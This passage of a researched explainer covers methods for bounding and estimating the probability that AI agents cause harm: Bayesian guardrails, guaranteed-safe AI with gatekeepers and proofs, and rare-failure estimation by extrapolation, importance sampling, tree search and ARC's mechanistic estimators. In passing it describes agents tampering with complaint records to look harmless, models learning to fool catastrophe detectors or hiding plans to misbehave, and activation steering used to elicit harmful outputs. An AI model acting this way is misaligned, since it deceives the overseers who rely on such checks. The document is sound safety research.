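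An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. In the second result, a theory therefore assigns a probability to each observation given everything before it. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

Let p be the current posterior of the true theory. Let T(z) be the probability that the true theory assigns to the next observation z, and let A(z) be the average of this probability over all theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is p · T(z)/A(z), so its inverse is (1/p) · A(z)/T(z). Averaging this inverse over observations drawn from the true theory weights each value by T(z), which cancels the T(z) in the denominator. The result is 1/p times the sum of A(z), and that sum is at most 1. The inverse posterior therefore does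 not grow on average. Ville's inequality, which also underlies the monitors for early stopping, then implies that the probability of it ever growing by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

To turn this into a bound on harm, the guardrail ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. It shortlists each theory whose posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If κ is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays on the shortlist at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, because the combined posterior never exceeds 1. The highest probability of harm that any shortlisted theory assigns to an action is then an upper bound on the true probability of harm. This bound holds for every action at every step, so the agent may choose its actions based on earlier results.

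In the example, κ must be below 1.67%, because δ = 5% and the prior is one third. With κ = 1.5%, the third theory stays on the shortlist after three harmless cancellations, and the bound is 60%. A fourth lowers the theory's posterior to 1.3%, so it drops off the shortlist and the bound falls to 2%. Dropping it would be a mistake if it were true, but the probability of four harmless cancellations in a row would then be only 2.6%, which is within the permitted 5%.

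The paper also gives a simpler bound, which divides the highest product of posterior and harm by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, this bound is 117% after three cancellations, which is vacuous, and 58% after four. The shortlist gives a much tighter bound but is harder to approximate when there are too many theories to list.

### If the true theory is not on the list

Everything so far depends on the true theory having a positive prior. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen otherwise. Suppose the coin is fair, but the only two theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Ten more heads than tails after 100 tosses would be unremarkable, yet it would give odds of about 4,800 to 1 for the first theory. Later, an excess of tails makes the second theory look just as certain, and the posterior keeps swinging between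 the two forever.

With independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. But a theory can predict ordinary bookings almost perfectly yet be badly wrong about a rare harm. The bound would then describe a world that resembles the airline's except in how likely that harm is.

To choose κ, the airline needs a lower bound on the prior probability of the true theory, without knowing which theory that is. Under the kind of prior used in compression bounds, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so for δ = 5%, κ has to be below 4 × 10⁻³². A full account of the airline's software, customers and weather would take far more than 100 bits, so κ would have to be even smaller. With such a small κ, the shortlist keeps almost every theory that the data do not flatly contradict, including many that predict disaster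 from harmless actions. Calibration, as in conformal prediction, needs no prior, but it bounds an average over exchangeable cases, not the risk of one action.

The meaning of "harm" must also be learnable from the data. Suppose the airline learns about harm from complaints. One theory predicts when customers are harmed, and another predicts when the database records a complaint. As long as every harmed customer complains and the records are correct, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can show which is right. An agent that closes complaints without solving them would look harmless under the second theory. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for a small enough κ, both theories remain on the shortlist until the records first become inaccurate. The guardrail can therefore reject the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering is harm under the true theory.

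### The exploding slot machine

The paper tests the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same kind. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and each pull adds random noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories, one for each possible hidden list, and prefers arms that it expects to give high rewards.

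The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold that is roughly the average reward of a typical best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. An episode lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several limits on the probability of harm.

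| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True theory (not available in practice) | Almost none at strict limits, many at a 10% limit | Generally higher than with the posterior average |
| Posterior average | None at strict limits, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Theory with the highest product | Few | Low |
| Shortlist, κ near 0 | Few, even at looser limits | Low, because it rejects almost every arm |
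| Shortlist, middling κ | Similar to the posterior average | Similar to the posterior average |
| Shortlist, κ near 1 | Frequent | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |

Limiting the risk of each pull to 10% does not prevent deaths, even with perfect knowledge of the risks, because a series of 25 pulls at that risk ends in an explosion 93% of the time.

The shortlist with an intermediate κ sometimes did better than the posterior average and sometimes worse, so the experiment does not show that this kind of caution gives a better trade-off between deaths and reward. The theorem also gives no useful guarantee at these settings. With a prior of 1/1,024, a 95% guarantee requires κ below about 0.00005, where the guardrail blocks nearly everything.

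For larger κ, the bound held much more often overall than the theorem guarantees, but the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true harm probability of 50%. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which an underestimate would have mattered less.

### From exact posteriors to neural networks

A computer can exactly update the probabilities of 1,024 theories, but not those of every plausible theory of an airline. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues ran no experiments with such approximations. They list as open problems how to estimate the posterior efficiently, how to search it for cautious theories while the agent waits, and how to correct for the network's mistakes. An agent that proposes actions might learn which ones the network wrongly rates as safe.

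*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a later paper by Bengio and others, reports that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on specialised theories short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to write down. In an Alignment Forum post introducing *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, one of its co-authors agreed that obtaining the posterior is probably the hard part. The post describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", not a formal proof of safety.

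Bengio is more hopeful about the effect of scale. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, he explains that more computation can bring the estimate closer to the exact posterior without any new data, so guardrails of this kind might improve as AI systems become more powerful. However, even an exact posterior is unreliable if the list of theories behind it is poor.

Bengio now pursues the idea at LawZero, a nonprofit that develops what it calls Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a model that estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. Its training data separate the fact that somebody made a claim from the claim itself, so the model should learn to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards the model for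 the effects of its predictions. The paper does not build such a model.

A guardrail then compares the predicted risks of releasing and withholding an answer by taking the difference in their *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A rise in risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7, as does a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. The guardrail uses the model's average over theories rather than the most cautious plausible theory, so it would reject the cancellation in the example only if the threshold were strict.

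The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a *dangerous* model, meaning one whose answers would raise the risk of harm too far despite the guardrail. It groups all possible models by their training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, when the weights are random, and C the largest factor by which training can raise the share in any group. The probability of a dangerous model is then at most C · R, because the share in every group is at most C · R after training and the overall probability is a weighted average of these shares. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

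Nobody can compute R or C in practice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is modest because nothing in training selects for such errors. Experiments could refute the claim that R is small but could not establish it. The definition of "dangerous" also depends on the posterior rather than the truth. The researchers say that their theorems do not settle whether the data allow the posterior to recognise a given hazard, so the assumption behind the earlier bounds is still an open question here.

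### Guaranteed safe AI

The harm bounds are one attempt to supply a part for a larger plan. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide quantitative safety guarantees based on three components:

- a *world model*, which predicts the effects of the AI's actions and may be a distribution over many theories
- a *safety specification*, which states what outcomes are unacceptable or how probable they may be
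- a *verifier*, which checks whether an action or a policy meets the specification according to the world model.

The verifier can be more or less strict. A weak one runs the world model many times and counts the harmful outcomes, so its estimate has the same sampling error as any test. The strictest produces a formal proof, and the Bayesian bound lies somewhere in between.

The physicist Max Tegmark argues for a strict guarantee. His talk *Provably Safe AI* calls for systems in which the laws of physics make harm impossible, even if a superintelligent adversary tries to cause it. An AI would write a tool and a proof that the tool meets a human specification. People would not have to understand the proof, because a program could check it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and the checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python.

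As a small demonstration, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to extract a Python program from it, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. No feasible number of black-box tests could show this, as Wu, Sima and Szpankowski proved for 32-bit addition. But the proof covers only the extracted program, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run that program instead of the network.

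### Critics and replies

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, names Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as its most substantive critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he points out that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

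Defenders of the proposal, including Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote it, accept this for large language models. They would leave the model unverified and put a *gatekeeper* between it and the world. The model must submit a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper only has to check the proof. This avoids having to verify the weights, but the proof must still refer to something outside the model.

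The critics mainly object, as Littlewood and Strigini did about proofs of software, that the formal model may not match the real world. Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* concludes that the proposal has moved the problem without solving it, and that researchers would do better to study the threats directly. Dickson similarly argues that engineers can prove that a spacecraft's software does what its designers intended, but not that the spacecraft will land. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that the user's machine was built to that design.

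Part of the disagreement is about what the advocates promise. Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This answers the objection that the plan demands certainty, but a proved bound is no more accurate than the world model used to derive it.

The two sides also disagree about what would have to be proved for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed DNA-making machines, which provably could not produce dangerous sequences. The critics took this to require a proof that a sequence is harmless to people, which is far beyond present biology. Omohundro replies that experts would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. This is much easier to prove, although people still have to get the list right and protect the machine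 from physical tampering.

Another possible answer is to use a world model that allows for everything the real system could do, and some things it could not. A proof about such a model also holds for the real system. But a model this broad may permit so much that nothing useful can be proved about it. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible".

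Each side is partly right about the airline. Its engineers wrote the refund system, so they could plausibly prove that a gatekeeper never lets the agent refund more than the fare or send money to a card the customer did not use. They have no comparable model of what a customer wants, so they could not prove that she got the right flight.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that people could avoid the risks of AI agents by building only verified tools. Explicit software would often perform worse than machine learning, and a user could turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. The defenders agree that tools are easy to turn into agents, and want gatekeepers in the surrounding infrastructure for that reason.

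### ARIA changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's organisers originally planned to show that leading AI models could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build support for deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

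In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, and ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected commercial models to acquire many of the abilities that the team was meant to develop, and thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant.

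Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 thesis, that the programme moved the £18 million intended for machine learning to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. A second reason for the change, also not a concession to the critics, was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore now tries to make society more resilient to powerful AI.

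Even so, most of the new targets are in areas where critics and defenders agree that proofs can work. The programme mainly aims to verify what AI systems produce, such as software, chip designs and cryptographic components, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in November was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly communicate over the open internet. In an earlier American military research programme, verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

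Later targets include control systems for energy and transport, some of which contain neural networks. For these, Ammann hopes to use *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check and whose existence implies that the system is safe. The programme aims to support specifications that set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, much like the comparison in LawZero's guardrail. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verifying consistency instead of correctness may be necessary.

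Hatfield-Dodds had welcomed the use of AI to write verified software, but said that it could not replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves. The thesis lists as an open question how far the programme can rely on AI agents, given doubts about their alignment. A small trusted program can check the agents' proofs, but people still have to check the specifications and the assumptions about the world.

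## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

Suppose the airline's agent sends one passenger's passport number to another in one request out of a million. A test of 10,000 requests has only a 1% chance of catching this, but an airline that handles ten million requests a year should expect about ten such leaks. By the rule of three, certifying a rate below one in a million would take about three million test requests without a leak. Researchers have tried to estimate such rates with fewer tests by extrapolating from the riskiest test cases, by searching for harmful outputs and correcting the estimate for that search, or by calculating the rate from the network's weights.

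A failure can be rare because few requests trigger it, or because the model's random choices seldom lead to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the second cause is common. The study put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

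### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A single test run shows only whether the model misbehaved that time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. A model may pass a test on two queries even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a billion and the other one in a thousand. The method uses a few hundred such values to forecast the largest value among many thousands of new queries from the same source.

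The forecast relies on *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three types. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type.

1. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With a Gumbel tail, these points lie close to a straight line.
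3. Fit the line by least squares.
4. Extend it to a share of 1/n, and convert the score at that point back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third at each further step gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

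The researchers tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they used a single pass through the model to measure the probability that each of four Claude models would give one particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

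The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a fit to ten points depends on which queries are in the sample, and they give no error bars.

They also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful, which is the number an airline would care about most. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit harm.

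The extrapolation is reliable only if the unseen queries continue the trend. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the agent leak data. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would not reveal the danger. The phrase would probably appear among 90,000 queries in deployment. The experiments also drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same distribution and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular model may answer billions of queries.

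Estimating p itself takes a lot of computation when many different answers would be harmful. In one such test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, and 100 answers are usually too few to detect an elicitation probability far below 1%. They suggest importance sampling as a way to measure it with less computation. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) instead predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one.

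### Sampling from a less safe model

*Importance sampling* runs a modified model that often produces harmful outputs, then weights each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. Conformal policy control uses the same weighting.

Suppose the agent has three possible replies to a certain message. Two of them leak a passport number, and their combined probability is 0.01%. The developer runs a modified agent 100 times, and each reply comes up as often as expected.

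| Reply | Original agent | Modified agent | Weight | Runs | Weighted count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 99.99% | 50% | not needed | 50 | 0 |
| Leak in the text | 0.009% | 30% | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.009 |
| Leak in an attachment | 0.001% | 20% | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.001 |

The weighted count is 0.010, and dividing it by 100 runs gives the correct 0.01%. The typical error of such an estimate is 13%. Plain sampling would need about 570,000 runs to be as accurate.

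The estimate is right on average as long as the modified agent can produce every harmful output that the original can, but a typical estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the original agent also leaks the number through a calendar invitation in 0.01% of cases, and the modified agent does so equally rarely. About 99 out of 100 estimates would miss this leak and come out near half the true rate, while the other would be about 50 times too high.

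Angell and colleagues create the modified model by *activation steering*. They compute the average difference between the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, and add it to the activations while the model generates text. Too much steering produces harmful text that the original model would never generate, so they also mix in the original's predictions or switch back to the original after some number of tokens. An automatic search chooses the settings. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

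They checked these estimates against 10,000 plain samples per request, too few to confirm the smallest ones. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but it was 0.15% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings with roughly the same meaning. The gap would still be large if the first estimate were off by a factor of a thousand, so a low estimate for one wording evidently gives little assurance about another customer's wording.

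The method also needs access to the model's weights, and mistakes by the model that judges harm affect its estimates. The experiments cover only single answers from models that do not reason at length. Applying the method to an agent's episodes would also require a simulated customer, and long episodes could have extreme importance weights, as in conformal policy control.

### Lower bounds that condemn but cannot clear

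Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, derive a bound on the probability of a harmful answer that does not depend on which answers happen to be sampled. All possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each step adds one token, and the model assigns each step a probability. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The method assumes that once an answer has become harmful, nothing added later makes it harmless. A search can therefore stop at the first harmful point on a path and count the whole probability of reaching it as harm.

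For example, the agent might begin its reply with "Sure" in 0.1% of cases, promise the passport number in half of those, and give the real number in a fifth of the cases where it makes that promise. This branch has a probability of 0.01%. If the search finds a second harmful branch with a probability of 0.002%, the total probability of harm for this prompt is at least 0.012%, whatever the rest of the tree contains.

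The researchers search mainly in branches that are probable and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. This resemblance is only a rule of thumb and can steer the search to the wrong branches. The bound is then lower than it could have been, but still valid.

An airline that accepts a leak in at most 0.001% of replies to this message can reject the agent on this evidence. An airline that accepts up to 0.1% still cannot approve it, because the search has covered only a small part of the tree and the rest may contain more leaks. A lower bound of zero is uninformative, because the search may have missed any leaks.

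Approval requires an upper bound on the probability of harm. In principle, the same search could provide one by adding up the probabilities of the harmless branches and subtracting the total from one. *Beaver* (2026) also explores the tree of outputs and maintains proven bounds on the probability that an output satisfies a constraint. But to certify a harm rate of at most one in a million, the search would have to find harmless branches that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. If each of 100 tokens carries two bits of uncertainty, a typical reply has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the search could never check enough replies one by one.

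Nazeri and colleagues tested small open models with a budget of about a thousand tokens. Plain sampling found no harm, and its upper bounds on the probability of harm stayed at several percent or more. The tree search usually found harmful answers, but its lower bounds were around one in a million at best and often many orders of magnitude smaller. Such a small bound is grounds for rejecting a model only if the user requires harm to be impossible. Almost no language model could meet that standard, because language models give nearly every text some probability. Most of the experiments also defined harm by a short list of forbidden words, which can occur in a harmless reply.

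Bengio and colleagues proposed a guardrail that gives an upper bound on harm for each action as the agent runs, but it requires a list of theories that includes the true one.

### Estimating from the network itself

Importance sampling and tree search have to find a harmful output before they can count it, which is sometimes infeasible. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the example of a model that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit number that looks random. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone who knows what the model computes can immediately estimate that hash's probability as 2⁻²⁵⁶.

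Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to estimate a network's behaviour from its structure. They tested estimation methods on one-, two- and four-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and the rare event was that a particular token became the model's top prediction. They chose events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about four billion runs. They then limited each method to compute equivalent to 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

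| Method | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling, position by position | Draws tokens that favour the event more often, treating each position separately | Best on smaller models |
| Importance sampling by random walk | Changes one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens | Best on larger models |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | Splits activations into two parts and recombines them | Third |
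| Gaussian fit | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

*Quadratic logit decomposition* can estimate the probability of an event that never occurred in the sampled runs. It records the network's last activations in each run and splits them into two uncorrelated parts. If the parts are independent, any first part could have occurred with any second part, so 65,536 runs provide about four billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the event.

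The comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of every method, because the researchers adjusted each method's raw estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to events whose true probabilities they knew. A developer trying to estimate an unmeasured failure would not have known probabilities to fit such a curve.

ARC continued to work on methods of this kind even though importance sampling had performed better. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which developers already do. Training a model to lower an estimate that doesn't need such inputs could reduce failures that nobody has found.

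### Wide random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's main result so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They estimate the average output of *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. MLPs are simple networks that alternate between multiplying their activations by a matrix of weights and applying a fixed function to each activation.

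The idea works even for a single neuron. If its input z is standard normal and its output is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or 0.399. An average over 100 samples would typically be off by 15%. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of activations, so its input is close to normal. The algorithm uses quantities called *cumulants* to track this approximation and the departures from it. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The higher ones are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure the departures.

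1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known.
2. Calculate how multiplication by the weights changes them.
3. Approximate the effect of the fixed function with a series, and drop the higher terms.
4. Repeat for each layer. The first cumulant of the output is the estimate.

No input passes through the network. The researchers proved that, for a network of width n and a small enough target error, the algorithm reaches the same accuracy as sampling in about 1/n of the time, up to a constant factor. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, and the accuracy is an average over random weights. With four hidden layers of width 256, the algorithm sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did. With eight layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because the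 researchers had not optimised the code.

For rare events, they changed the last step so that the network's average output was the probability that a value exceeded a threshold. They allowed the algorithm about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Plain sampling with that many runs cannot resolve probabilities much below one in 5,695, but the algorithm sometimes had a relative error below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, or about two in a million. Plain sampling would need about six million runs to reach that accuracy.

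### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that something similar is possible for every network. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states this belief as the *matching sampling principle*. For any network architecture there should be an estimator, and for any weights an explanation at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that for every tolerance ε the estimator

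- takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network
- has a mean squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the output, as an average over 1/ε² random runs would
- is *mechanistic*.

The explanation could make the estimate trivial by containing the answer. To prevent this, the network also receives a second, randomly chosen input, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over the possible choices of that input.

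ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Suppose a function of n bits returns 1 on all 100 inputs tried, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, which takes the unchecked inputs to average 0, until an explanation showed why they should also return 1.

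An estimator would have to beat sampling to help with rare failures. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs.

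### From random networks to trained agents

The algorithm for random networks drops high-order cumulants, but deployed networks are trained, and training can make particular ones important. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the explanation with every step of training. The "train and explain" version of the principle requires that finding the explanation take at most a constant factor longer than training.

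That step is still missing, even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on most of the larger models in *AlgZoo*, its collection of models with fewer than 1,500 weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer, writing for himself, says that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into an explanation, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC and the platform AIcrowd have also set up a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, but the announcement limits it to random networks. AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

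The explanation also has to cover the right details. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* points out that a hidden plan to misbehave may contribute nothing to a model's performance in training. A procedure for finding explanations would have to describe such a plan reliably without filling the explanation's limited length with countless irrelevant details. A commenter who has since returned to ARC replies that the answers are much clearer in 2026 than they were a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting.

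Another objection is that ARC's scheme assumes a *catastrophe detector*, a program that reads the model's output and decides whether it is catastrophic. *Competing with sampling* accepts that a model smarter than the detector could learn to fool it, but mostly leaves this problem aside. One idea is to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but Winer writes that nobody has turned this into a well-defined conjecture and that work on it is mostly on hold. The assumption is much less demanding in the airline example, because a leaked passport number is easier to recognise than a catastrophe.

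Customers' messages do not follow a normal distribution, which adds a further difficulty. Winer would learn their distribution from samples and use mechanistic analysis only on the model, because training may have shaped the model to deceive people, whereas nothing has shaped nature to do so. This seems reasonable for ordinary customers, but less so for those who write messages to exploit the agent.

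Finally, the estimates depend on unproved assumptions, usually that certain quantities are independent. Winer's example is the share of whole numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. An estimator could assume that the share is about half and that whether one number has an even count is independent of whether the others do. Mathematicians have proved only the first assumption, and Winer concedes that an estimator built on both could perform terribly. ARC replies that if the independence assumption is false, there must be a reason, and an explanation that includes that reason would correct the estimate.

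This reply does not help a developer who lacks the reason and does not know it is missing. A Clopper-Pearson bound, by contrast, holds for any network as long as the tests are independent draws. ARC also doesn't require the estimator to verify its explanation. It argues that a solution to "train and explain" would guarantee its own accuracy, on average over the randomness of training, but no such solution exists yet for a fully trained network.

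Until then, the only way to check an estimate is to compare it with the rate found by sampling, as Wu and Hilton did with four billion runs of small models. Confirming a rate of one in a million to within 30% takes about 11 million runs. At three cents per episode, that would cost the airline about $330,000, and confirming a rate of one in a billion would cost about $330 million.
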